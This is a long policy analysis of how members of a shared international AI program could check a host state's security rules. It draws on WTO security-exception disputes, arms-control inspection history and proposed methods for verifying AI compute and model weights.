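The American objection to the rulings also applies to AI, however. In *Statements by the United States* (2023), published by the Office of the US Trade Representative, the American ambassador complained that the panels would let a state protect itself only after irreparable damage. The theft of model weights causes such damage, because the owner can't get them back from a thief who has copied them. The audit should therefore count a well-supported forecast of theft as a threat, even if no theft has occurred.

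### Can a state be the only judge?

The United States also argued that no panel should have heard these cases. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023) reports that the United States first claimed that the words "which it considers" applied to the whole provision, so a state would decide for itself even whether there was an emergency. American lawyers looked for support in the other official languages. USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2021) notes that the Spanish version uses a subjunctive verb, which they took to refer to a state's belief rather than an objective fact.

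A USTR paper for WTO members (2025) describes judgments about security as "subjective assessments that only a Member may make". In March, the United States asked members to adopt this reading formally (*Further Perspectives on WTO Reform*, 2026). A panel would then only note that a state had claimed the security exception.

The negotiations of 1947 give some support to both sides. The American delegate wanted to prevent commercial measures from passing as security measures, which is difficult if nobody may check. But he also told the Australian delegate that an action under the exception would not count as a violation, although a state harmed by it could seek redress.

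American officials argue that review is futile because no state will withdraw a measure it considers essential to its security. Their own conduct supports this claim but also helps make it true. In January 2023, the United States appealed the steel rulings to an appeals body that had too few members to hear a case. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *WTO Reform Should Include Clarification of National Security Exception, U.S. Says*, this left the tariffs in place and prevented the complainants from getting permission to retaliate. The body has too few members because the United States keeps blocking appointments, 100 times so far according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. The host of a shared program could avoid review in the same way if it could block appointments to the program's appeal panel.

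Slowness would be a problem even with a working appeals body. Ukraine's case took almost 31 months from its request for consultations to the panel's report. If the length of task that AI can do doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 200 in that time.

If the host, A, were the only judge of its security rules, its claim that they were needed for security would not reassure its partner, B, because a host hiding a national project would make the same claim.

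#### Compensation without a verdict

*The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) describes a compromise that the Biden administration proposed in December 2024. A state harmed by a security measure could ask for "rebalancing", a compensating change in trade terms, and nobody would rule on the measure itself. The post raises the question of whether the Trump administration still supports this, which its March paper leaves open. The ministerial conference that month ended in impasse, and USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) acknowledges that the American reform agenda did not move forward.

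Rebalancing could work well in a shared program. In the earlier example, a strict rule brought A an expected net gain of 2 billion euros and B a net loss of 1.5 billion. If A paid B 1.7 billion, the rule would leave A 300 million and B 200 million better off, and they would not have to agree about A's motives.

But the payment doesn't reveal those motives either. If A has a hidden project, it might pay even more willingly, because it gains more from the rule. And if B fears that A will get a lasting lead in AI, B may not be able to say how much compensation would be enough.

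### Who can judge secret evidence

An auditor can't check a threat that A won't describe. In the earlier spiral of suspicion, A closed two compartments because of intelligence about foreign recruiters that it couldn't share. USTR similarly argues that talks on economic security at the WTO involve sensitive information and can be risky among states with very different values.

Sometimes public evidence is enough. Russia only hinted at the emergency it meant, and the panel identified it from publicly known facts. B could likewise accept, without seeing any secrets, that foreign agencies want the weights. But it would still not know whether those two compartments were closed because of a real threat.

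A joint panel of security-cleared members, perhaps two from A, two from B and a chair from another state, could read the intelligence itself and report only whether it supported the rule. This would convince B more than anything else, since its own people would have seen the evidence. It would also worry A the most, because B's panelists might reveal the source at home.

A's clearance office could abuse its power by rejecting every panelist it disliked. To prevent this, B could propose ten people and let A reject no more than five. The WTO avoids deadlock by having its director-general choose the panelists if a party asks, as Ukraine did in the Russian case.

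British courts use a similar arrangement, in which a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees secret evidence on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. After reading the evidence, the advocate normally can't discuss the case with that person, and so can't ask for an innocent explanation. B's panelists would have the same problem if A's evidence concerned one of B's engineers. For example, they couldn't ask her whether an apparent meeting with a foreign agent was actually a job interview.

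Neutral experts from outside the program would be better suited to technical questions. They wouldn't need to know A's source to judge whether closing a compartment would stop a recruited insider, or whether requiring two people to approve each download would work just as well. But few people understand how developers train the most advanced models, and most of them work for companies that have a stake in the answer. AI experts also have no particular skill in telling a genuine intelligence report from an invented one.

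A could instead give B a summary, for example that a foreign service had approached three members of staff that year. In 2009 Britain's highest court set a similar requirement for control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. Suspects had to be told enough about the allegations to instruct their special advocates, even if the evidence stayed secret. A summary is easy for A to provide and exposes little, but a cheating host can write one too.

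Some invented probabilities illustrate how much better a joint panel might be than a summary from the host. After two of A's rules, B's suspicion that A was seeking an advantage stood at 36%, above the 30% at which B should leave. Suppose that an honest host would produce a convincing summary 95% of the time and a cheating host 90% of the time. A convincing summary then lowers B's suspicion only to about 35%. Now suppose that a joint panel reads the evidence and would confirm the threat for 90% of honest hosts and 50% of cheating ones, since half of the cheating hosts cite a real threat. If the panel confirms the threat, B's suspicion falls to about 24%, and B can stay. If it doesn't, the suspicion rises to about 74%.

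The members could combine these methods. The panel would check the intelligence and vouch for a summary that B's government may read, while neutral experts would review the technical case for the rule. A would show a handful of people the evidence for one rule, which is much less than inspectors would see on a visit to its laboratories. An honest A would therefore have less reason to refuse, so B could infer more from a refusal.

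## Inspecting each other's sites without exposing secrets

Inspectors looking for a hidden national project would see far more of State A's secrets than a joint panel judging one security rule, so A would be reluctant to admit them even if it had no such project.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because they are reluctant to let rivals inspect their sites. Inspections can remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why agreements are rare. But inspectors who see enough to catch a cheat, it argues, may also see enough to help their own side in a war or an arms race.

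### How much an inspector must see

In their model, one state may secretly build arms and another may inspect it. Here A is the state that might cheat and State B is the inspector. In each period, A's hidden project succeeds with probability *p*. It costs *k* per period, and success is worth *G* to A. The agreement makes the two states better off by *S* in total, and B can offer A at most that much for keeping its word. If *q* is the chance that B detects the project in a given period, A will keep its word only if

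[*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

leaving out a small discount for future gains. The left side is the reward A can expect to lose by cheating. A loses it if the project succeeds, because in the model nobody can hide a success, and also if the project fails and B detects it. The right side is what A can expect to gain.

Suppose the project has a 10% chance of success, costs 1 and would be worth 50, and the agreement is worth 10. The condition becomes 1 + 9*q* ≥ 4, so B needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the project. If success were worth 100, B would need an 89% chance.

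Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum, above which B would learn so much that it would rather use the information against A than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If A can safely accept visits that give B up to a 50% chance of detection, a deal is possible when the project is worth 50 but not when it is worth 100.

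If B's spies and satellites already provide the required transparency, B doesn't need inspectors. If inspections reveal nothing except cheating, a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because the inspections can be as thorough as B likes. So a method that keeps inspectors from learning A's other secrets can help an agreement as much as one that makes them better at catching A. Coe and Vaynman show in their online appendix that the main results still hold when both states may arm.

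The formula assumes that success becomes public. This is less likely for a hidden AI laboratory than for a new weapon that a state wants to frighten its rivals with, since A could finish a model and use it quietly for years. B would then need a higher chance of detection than the formula gives.

#### Battleships, bombers and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count them. Aircraft were harder to limit, because a factory that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections, and Britain refused them, partly because inspectors would discover how little war material it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard." The powers never agreed on limits for aircraft. A hall of AI chips is more like an aircraft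 factory than a battleship, because it too can switch from civilian to military work.

In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles. American officials later realized that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American stealth and radar technology. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, they proposed stationing inspectors at a single missile factory with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. Both sides signed the treaty knowing that this system could miss some violations.

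The Soviet military objected to inspections on security grounds, and the political leadership had to overrule it. According to Coe and Vaynman, the politicians concluded that the military was more concerned with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. The security reason was therefore largely a pretext, though for hiding something embarrassing rather than dangerous.

That episode also suggests a weakness in the evidence, since officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can always say they are worried about spies, even in secret papers. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics, which earlier scholars thought was the main obstacle to arms control, is so difficult because any inspection a government could safely accept leaves the other side's hawks unsatisfied. Their cases cover almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, which makes the trade-off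 hard to dismiss as rare, but we can't tell from them how often it was decisive.

The same inspection request may also get a different answer at another time. In the 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that changes of leadership and social unrest can make arms control possible. During such periods, rivals that had expected each other to cheat sometimes take a calculated risk and accept intensive inspections.

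### Ways to limit what inspectors learn

#### Surprise visits to centrifuge plants

A gas centrifuge plant enriches uranium by spinning it at high speed. The same machines can make reactor fuel or, with some changes, material for a bomb. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) need to know that a plant makes only what its operator declares. But the operator wants to keep the machines' design secret from competitors, and other governments want to keep it from states that might use it to build a bomb.

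*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) describes how disputes over access delayed a standard inspection method for more than a decade. In the early 1980s, the six countries with centrifuge technology settled on limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may arrive unannounced a limited number of times a year, and the operator must let them into the centrifuge hall within two hours. That is enough time to cover sensitive equipment, but not to rebuild pipework that had been set up to make bomb material.

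A few surprise visits can catch a long violation. If a visit on any day of a violation exposes it, and inspectors choose their days at random, the chances are:

| Length of violation | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 29% | 64% |
| 90 days | 68% | 97% |

Training an advanced model can take months, so B might need only about a dozen visits a year. But a data center, unlike a centrifuge plant, can stop a forbidden job in seconds, so two hours' warning would be far too long unless the computers had already made a record that A could not change.

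Three of the six countries, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, shared an enrichment program and quarreled with one another as well as with the inspectors. By late 1981, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would agree on terms for the plant at Almelo without them. Walker thinks the partnership was still worth the trouble because it discouraged the spread of nuclear weapons. Members of a shared AI program would probably do better to settle their inspection rules before they choose a host.

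#### Managed access

Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* describes how it would work in a challenge inspection, where one member demands the inspection of a suspicious site in another. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. It may also ask the inspectors to enter only a fixed share of the buildings, which they choose.

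A state that uses these rights to refuse full access to something must make "every reasonable effort" to show in another way that it has nothing to do with the suspected violation. For example, the state might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. B could ask for the same rule in A's data centers. A could then hide a military computer, but it would have to offer another way to show that the computer was not training a secret model.

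Letting inspectors choose the buildings works best against large violations. Suppose A has 20 halls and lets B's inspectors enter any five. If A uses one hall for a hidden project, the inspectors have a 25% chance of picking it. If A uses four, they have a 72% chance of picking at least one.

The timetable works better for chemicals than for data. The state gets 12 hours' notice and can keep inspectors outside for up to 108 hours after they arrive, so it may have five days to prepare. While they wait, the inspectors can search trucks leaving the site, but not people or their private cars, which could be carrying a copy of the weights.

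When *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) was published, the treaty had been in effect for 23 years and no state had used the challenge inspection procedure. The rules may have deterred some violations just by existing. But demanding a challenge inspection means publicly accusing another government, which B would also hesitate to do to a partner. Routine visits that need no accusation would be easier to use.

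#### Information barriers

An information barrier takes a sensitive measurement and shows the inspector only an answer in an agreed form, such as yes or no. Norway and the United Kingdom designed one together to check the dismantling of nuclear warheads, and describe it in *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010). A detector measures the radiation from a sealed container. A green light means the declared material is inside, and a red light means it is absent or there is too little of it. The device then deletes the measurement.

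Britain and Norway tested it in June 2009 with a mock bomb that contained radioactive cobalt. Norway played a nuclear power called Torland, and Britain played the inspectors from Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons. Reversing the roles kept real British secrets out of the exercise. The hosts took away the inspectors' phones and watches, escorted them everywhere, and gave them numbered notepads that they had to hand back for review.

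The barrier gave the correct answer all four times, but other measures failed. Some seals peeled off the painted walls. At times the inspectors outnumbered their escorts and could have taken measurements unsupervised. The hosts had also covered tools that could have concealed diverted material. Both teams still reported high confidence that they had met their obligations. Their confidence is weak evidence of how rivals would feel, since Norway and Britain are allies and neither had anything to lose.

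The device also could confirm only that the object matched what the host had declared, not that it was a real weapon. Specialists call this limitation the initialization problem. A similar device in A's data center might check whether a job exceeded an agreed number of operations, or whether a file of weights matched one from the shared program. If A gave the device the wrong file, the result would be correct for that file but useless to the inspectors.

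Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if there are enough of them. With ten well-chosen questions, B could identify any whole number between 1 and 1,000, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The Norwegian hosts noticed the same problem with documents, which could be harmless separately but sensitive together. A and B should therefore agree on the questions, and on how often B may ask them, before the first visit.

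#### Inspecting the powerful state too

In the 1960s, negotiators were drafting the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would require inspections of civilian nuclear industries in states without the bomb but not in the nuclear powers. West Germany, Japan and others complained that inspectors would burden their companies and might leak the companies' methods, while American competitors would not be inspected. On December 2, 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear sites as well, except those with direct significance for national security.

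Johnson's offer addressed the commercial disadvantage, the first of B's three claims (unequal harm). Such inspections could hardly expose a hidden American weapons program, because the United States already had nuclear weapons and had excluded the sites that mattered. The remaining fear, that inspectors will leak trade secrets, needs a separate promise. For example, a protocol published by the UK government (2024) requires the IAEA to take every precaution to protect British commercial and industrial secrets.

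A could similarly offer to open its own companies' data centers to the inspectors it wants to send to B's. B should read A's list of exceptions carefully, because if A were cheating, it would put its hidden laboratory on that list. But A would probably want to exclude its intelligence service's computers even if it were honest, so some other check would have to cover whatever A excluded.

### Two failed inspections

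#### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to find and eliminate its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs. The inspectors had good reason to be suspicious, because Iraq hid most of its biological program for years. They learned of the hidden work only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected following a family dispute.

By 1996, Iraq had suspended its weapons programs but still obstructed inspectors at certain sites. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, explain that the most disputed sites were Saddam's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office had concealed the weapons programs, but it also protected Saddam. Inspectors could not investigate either without learning how to get past his guards.

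Saddam had reason to worry about this because the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he still had weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out the other explanation. The United States invaded in 2003 and found none. Coe and Vaynman think the war would not have happened if inspections had not threatened the regime. That is hard to prove, since American leaders had other reasons to want Saddam gone. But his refusals were weak evidence of weapons, just as in the earlier example A's refusal to open its intelligence service's computers barely changed B's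 suspicion.

A neutral inspection body would not have been enough to solve this problem, since the United Nations was already supposed to be neutral. It depended on member states for experts, equipment and intelligence, and the governments that knew most about Iraqi weapons also had the best spies. The chemical weapons treaty reduces the risk by keeping citizens of the accusing and accused states off the inspection team. An AI inspectorate would struggle to staff its teams under that rule if most of the people who understood advanced training came from A and B.

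#### Biological sites in the 1990s

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Part of the program operated inside Biopreparat, an organization that also did civilian pharmaceutical work. Vladimir Pasechnik, who headed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and exposed the program.

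British and American experts toured four Soviet institutes in January 1991 and got evasive answers. A Soviet team toured American sites that December. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the biological weapons program, and in September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to a series of visits, beginning with nonmilitary sites. Russian inspectors chose to visit, among other places, a Pfizer plant in Indiana that the US government had built during the Second World War to make biological weapons.

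The visits settled very little. Tanks that grow microbes for antibiotics can also grow them for weapons, so inspectors on both sides could find suspicious-looking equipment and the hosts could explain it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to limit a military technology without giving up its civilian uses. The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s.

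Reciprocity had made Johnson's offer reassuring in 1967, but here it made the inspectors' work harder. Whenever the Western governments asked for more access in Russia, Russia could ask for the same in the United States and Britain, where some sites belonged to private companies with their own secrets. The earlier deception also made every evasive answer look like proof that the program was continuing. Similarly, B would find it hard to trust A after discovering one hidden laboratory, even if A then closed it.

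In both countries, a defector exposed the biological program, and inspectors later added detail in Iraq. B would therefore be unwise to rely on visits without also giving A's staff a safe way to talk.

### An AI inspection step by step

Suppose B's inspectors visit a data center in A with 10,000 declared chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes most of the tools the inspectors would need.

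The inspectors first check that the chips are there. They don't have to look at all 10,000. If A had removed 500 of them and the inspectors looked for 60 chosen at random by serial number, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Cameras pointed at the racks and joint checks at the gates would show whether A moved chips between visits.

Inspectors also need a record of what the chips have done. A's computers log every job as it runs, and at the end of each day A gives B a short code, called a hash, computed from the log. B can't read the log from the hash, but if A later changes the log, the two will no longer match. Inspectors can therefore check the log for forbidden jobs that A stopped before they arrived.

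The inspectors then choose some of the logged work at random and run it again to see whether they get the declared result. In the earlier example of compute accounting, about 15% of a data center's monthly chip time was unaccounted for. If A had disguised that time as ordinary work, and B's inspectors reran 20 randomly chosen segments of equal length, the chance of catching at least one false entry would be

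1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 96%

They would have to tolerate small differences in the weights, because two computers can round numbers slightly differently. They would also need power readings, since this check can't find work that A never logged.

Rerunning a job requires its code, its data and sometimes the weights, which may be A's most valuable secrets. The inspectors would therefore rerun it in a separate data center that both states trusted, and the center would report only whether the result matched. In the model, this raises the chance of detection while B still learns little by accident.

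Interviews can clear up what the records don't explain. If the log shows that 2,000 chips were idle for three weeks, inspectors could ask each technician on duty separately why. If the cause was a cooling failure, the technicians would give similar accounts and there would be a repair bill. An interviewer doesn't need to know much about A's methods to ask such questions.

#### Evaluators who stay

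An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI developer for months or longer, testing models and watching how the developer makes decisions. In his September essay, Amodei asked companies to admit such evaluators. METR did a shorter version of this when it reviewed internal data at Anthropic for 11 weeks. Anthropic redacted parts of the public report, which showed that a host can let an evaluator see the evidence without letting others judge it.

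In a shared program, B could place evaluators in A's national laboratories as well as the joint laboratory. The evaluators would notice changes that a visitor might miss, such as a team that suddenly stopped coming to meetings. But they would also learn much about A's methods, and one of them could be a spy, as Klaus Fuchs was at Los Alamos. A might prefer evaluators from a third state who reported only on agreed questions.

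Long stays can also make evaluators too trusting. Norway and the United Kingdom found that hosts and inspectors became friendlier as their exercise went on, which helped build trust but threatened the inspectors' detachment. Replacing evaluators every year would help, but A would have to share its secrets with more people.

#### What is ready

Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they examine need years of research, but that physical access can often replace the missing technology. These are their estimates for several of them, along with substitutes that inspectors could use in the meantime:

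| Method | Estimated readiness | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and checking their identities | Less than a year | None needed |
| Joint monitoring of data center gates | Less than two years | Frequent visits |
| Chips that report their own location | Two to four years | Visits and cameras |
| A secure processor beside each chip | One to two years to develop, about another to produce and fit | Limits on the connections between groups of chips |
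| Rerunning declared work | Difficult without hardware that both sides trust | Temporary access to code, followed by power readings |

The limits on connections are the most useful substitute. Thousands of chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while answering questions in text requires much less. Inspectors could therefore divide the 10,000 chips into about 78 groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. They would check the cables and leave cameras behind, without seeing A's code. The limits would also block some legitimate work, such as generating video, and new training methods might get around them.

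For the last row, an inspector would read the code once while measuring the chips' power use, then compare later readings with those measurements. A would reveal its code for one afternoon instead of repeatedly. But if A updated the model every week, the inspector would have to keep coming back.

Physical access carries a security risk in Coe and Vaynman's model. A camera or a visitor usually reveals more than a well-designed device that outputs only yes or no. Sending people because the technology isn't ready may give B enough transparency but violate A's security requirement. B could start with the sites where A has least to hide, such as commercial data centers, and wait for better equipment before asking to enter the others.

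### Trusting the equipment

Inspectors fear that the host has rigged the measuring device to give a false answer, and the host fears that the inspectors have hidden a recorder in it. Whoever supplies the device can tamper with it more easily. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a monitor for centrifuge plants that measures how enriched the uranium is. The measurement requires the gas pressure, which generally comes from instruments that the plant's operator controls. An operator that falsified the pressure could cause a wrong enrichment reading even if nobody had tampered with the monitor.

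Letting the other side look is a weak remedy. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes how American scientists showed Russian visitors a device that tested plutonium behind an information barrier. The visitors chose which sample to measure again, watched the device shut down when somebody tried to breach the barrier, and examined the equipment up close. A demonstration like this is better than a written description, but visitors can't see what is inside a chip.

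Britain and Norway jointly designed their barrier from ordinary commercial parts that are easy to inspect. The host could swap any module at the inspectors' request and let them take the old one away to examine. After the barrier had been used, the inspectors could still check every module except the one that had processed the secret data. The two countries never fully tested equipment supplied by the host, and they regarded this as vital work still to be done.

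Random choice can protect the inspectors without exposing secrets. Suppose A supplies ten identical devices. B's inspectors randomly pick one to use and five others to take apart. If A has rigged one device, the inspectors have a 10% chance of using it. If A has rigged three, the chance that they use a rigged one and find nothing wrong with the five they dismantle falls to 5%. A's chance of success never exceeds 10%, provided that tampering is visible when a device is open. A flaw in the shared design would be in all ten, so B's engineers would have to help design them.

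R&D World describes another approach, CONFIDANTE, which checks warheads using a zero-knowledge proof, a way to show that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Unlike other systems of this kind, CONFIDANTE does not rely on an instrument preloaded with sensitive data. Inspectors make the measurement themselves, in real time, without seeing the warhead's design.

AI inspections are harder because rerunning work takes powerful chips, and neither side can easily check a chip's billions of transistors for a hidden function. China's accusations about the H20 chip suggest that a manufacturer's denial would help little. A and B could each supply a computer and run the same sample on both, in a shielded room with no outside connection so that neither computer could send data out. If A had rigged its computer to approve everything, B's would give a different answer. A could destroy the storage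 in both computers afterward.

All this will take time. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) reported that American and British specialists had worked together on warhead verification for 15 years, and it still described the results as a basis for developing more advanced equipment, even though the two countries were allies with long experience of sharing nuclear secrets. A and B could shorten the process by practicing on an old model whose weights are already public. The inspectors could try to cheat and the hosts could try to hide a training run without either side putting valuable secrets at risk.

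## Designing a shared program so that security rules favor no one

State B would have less to inspect if State A had less power over the program. In the invented case, A stores the only copy of the weights, grants security clearances to every member's staff and hosts the machines. The members could divide these powers in the founding treaty. Four published designs divide some of them, but each leaves out something B would want to know before signing.

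### Four published designs

Forethought models its proposed project on Intelsat, the satellite organization in which the United States held most of the votes. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries that the chip industry depends on, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make most decisions alone because they need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights or amending the treaty, need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. Security rules are not listed among them, so the United States could presumably tighten those rules on its own. The author calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

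Miles Brundage's "CERN for AI" is a looser plan. He wants members to reach the highest level of security before they pool their methods. He also separates the AI's location from control over it, so many countries could govern the use of machines kept at one site. Brundage leaves the voting rules open but suggests that randomly selected people make some of the decisions, since they would have no project of their own to protect. They would still have to ask experts whether a security rule was necessary, and A would have the most experts.

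*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has the most detailed plan for security rules. The program's managers and a board of independent experts would draft a security framework. Representatives of the member states would approve it, and the experts would audit how the managers applied it. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and work only on less sensitive projects.

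Petropoulos and colleagues also want a plan that settles in advance what happens when AI reaches certain abilities. The plan might require wider security clearances or stricter vetting. B could then compare a new restriction with what it had agreed to in calmer times. But if A's specialists ran the tests, A could strongly influence when the restrictions began.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), hosted by a research group at Oxford, proposes a program that leaves out both the United States and China. Its members would be "bridge powers", countries that have AI talent and chips but not enough to keep up alone. They would share the costs and concentrate the work at a few core sites. The founders would decide later how to release the models.

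| | Forethought | Brundage | Abecassis and colleagues | Petropoulos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | Each founder holds an encrypted part, if this is feasible | Secure data centers; removing weights takes a visible decision by many people | Not stated | The program, which may license some models to trusted firms |
| Who clears staff? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Clearances needed; investigating authority not stated |
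| Who can change a security rule? | Apparently the United States alone, unless the treaty has to change | Left open | Not stated | Member states approve the framework; major decisions need a weighted supermajority |
| What national projects may members keep? | Large training runs only with approval and oversight | Smaller projects; treatment of large ones depends on the stage | No limit stated | No limit in the membership rules |
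| Who benefits? | Members in proportion to investment, with a share for cooperative outsiders | Everyone, but commercial terms left open | Members, through guaranteed access and licenses | The public through open models, then licensed firms and paying users as models become more dangerous |

The empty answers about clearance are the most serious gap for B, because clearance decides which of its engineers learn to build the models.

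The voting rules also need more thought than they get in the designs. If votes are proportional to contributions, A has 60% of them and B has 40%. With a simple majority, A can impose any rule. With a two-thirds majority, B can block a new rule, but A can block the repeal of an old one. The members could avoid this by making rules lapse each year unless two thirds vote to renew them. B could then remove the program's security protections by voting against renewal, so a few basic ones would have to stay in force until two thirds voted to remove them.

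### Keys that several members hold

One standard way to divide control of the weights, as Forethought wants, is to encrypt them and split the key. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not. Suppose the program has a third member, C, and any two of the three should be able to unlock the weights:

1. The program encrypts the weights with a secret number, say 7.
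2. A trusted device picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*.
3. It gives each member one point on the line. A gets (1, 10), B gets (2, 13) and C gets (3, 16).
4. The device erases the line and the key.
5. When A and C want to run the model, they enter their points. The line rises by 6 over a distance of 2, so its slope is 3, and it crosses the axis at 10 − 3 = 7.

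A's point alone is useless, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and slightly different arithmetic, and they replace the line with a curve if more than two members must agree. In Forethought's project, six of the nine founders listed above would have to take part. The United States would need five partners, and the other eight could unlock the weights without it.

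Splitting the key affects both theft and reliability. Suppose that on any given day each member has a 5% chance of failing to supply its part, and that over a year a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any one part. If these events are independent, the results are:

| Parts needed | Model available on a given day | Thief can unlock the weights within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 90% | 0.25% |
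| 2 of 3 | 99% | 0.7% |
| 6 of 9 | 99.9% | about 1 in 870,000 |

The favorable result in the bottom row depends on the assumption that members act independently. In a political quarrel, four allies might withhold their parts on the same day, which would be enough to lock everyone out.

If only A and B belong to the program, both must supply their parts to open the archive. This prevents A from opening it in secret, as B wanted, but it also lets either of them stop the program over an unrelated argument about tariffs. Adding C removes the deadlock, but it also lets A and C carry on without B. B is then protected only if C is not too close to A.

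The keys protect only the stored weights. A chip running or training the model needs the weights decrypted, and in the example that chip is on A's territory. Some chips have sealed areas meant to keep out even the machine's owner, but Brundage notes that when he wrote, a full-size model did not fit in them and people generally considered them impractical for the most advanced systems. Until the chips improve, B would still need to monitor the cables leaving the data center.

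Forethought's proposal adds kill switches to the data centers and gives the leaders of all founding states access to them. It doesn't specify whether one founder could use the switch alone. If one could, the most nervous member would decide whether the program kept running. If several had to agree, A could keep using the data centers while they argued.

### A jointly staffed security office

None of the designs specifies how a joint office would clear staff, but the members could build a process from familiar procedures. A and B would write the criteria together and each send investigators. The applicant's home state would collect the records, since it can reach them most easily. An officer from A and one from B would then read the same file and decide within, say, 60 days. If they disagreed or missed the deadline, an officer from a third state would decide.

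In the earlier example, B's engineers waited nine months while A's started in the first week. Under these rules, B would have its own officer present and would know which files were late. If A's officer kept refusing B's chip designers, each refusal would at least include the officer's name and a reason.

How the two officers combine their judgments matters a great deal. Suppose that each state's investigators catch 80% of spies and wrongly refuse 10% of honest applicants, and that their mistakes are independent:

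| Who must approve | Spies admitted | Honest applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| One state alone | 20% | 10% |
| Both states | 4% | 19% |
| Either state | 36% | 1% |

Requiring both approvals keeps out most spies but nearly doubles the number of honest people turned away. It also lets each state veto the other's staff, so the third officer has to limit how the states use that power.

The office itself is the new weakness, because its files would describe the private lives of everyone in the program and its staff would know where the defenses were weak. A foreign intelligence service that recruited one of B's investigators would learn about A's people as well as B's. A might also keep its best intelligence out of the joint files, and B would then again have to judge refusals that nobody could explain.

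Testing the defenses raises the same difficulty. Brundage suggests that the NSA might regularly try to break into the program's chips and data centers, but he admits that American security agencies could then capture the program, or appear to have done so. The NSA would also learn from these tests how to break in. A and B could send a mixed team instead, but both governments would then know every flaw the team found and could exploit it until someone fixed it.

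Office staff would be the first to notice if a superior told them to process B's files slowly. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for technical staff in a purely American project to dispute safety decisions. A surrogate would argue for them and keep their names secret. A joint office could offer the same channel to a clerk who suspected a pretext, though in a small office colleagues might easily guess who had complained.

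### A neutral or divided site

CERN is based in Geneva, in a country that belongs to no military alliance. A and B could likewise put their data center in a nonaligned country, State C, provided that C did not have its own AI program. C would agree by treaty that its police could enter only with permission from both A and B. Guards from A and B would staff the gates together, and neither government's courts would have authority over the machines.

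If C, a small neutral state, hosted the program instead of A, B would no longer have to worry about an order from A's trade ministry. But C could cut off the electricity, or A could press it to do so with a loan or a threat. C might also have a weaker counterintelligence service than A, and spies who wanted the weights would try to steal them there.

The members could instead divide the hardware, as Forethought suggests. If A and B each had a full copy of the model, neither could cut the other off, but thieves would have two sites to target. If each site had an independent 5% chance of theft per year, the chance of losing the weights at least once in a year would be almost 10%. Each government could also leave the program and take its copy with it.

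Splitting one model between the sites would avoid this. A's chips could store the first half of the model's layers and B's the second half, so neither could run it alone. But a long-distance connection would slow training. Abecassis and colleagues think separate data centers could share some of the work, although they expect concentrated computing power to keep a small advantage.

One example is a French and British collaboration on federated learning, in which several centers train a model together without handing over their data. Usually, each center trains its own copy of the model and sends only the changes to the others. This suits hospitals with confidential records, but it helps B less, because B wants to control the weights and every center would have them.

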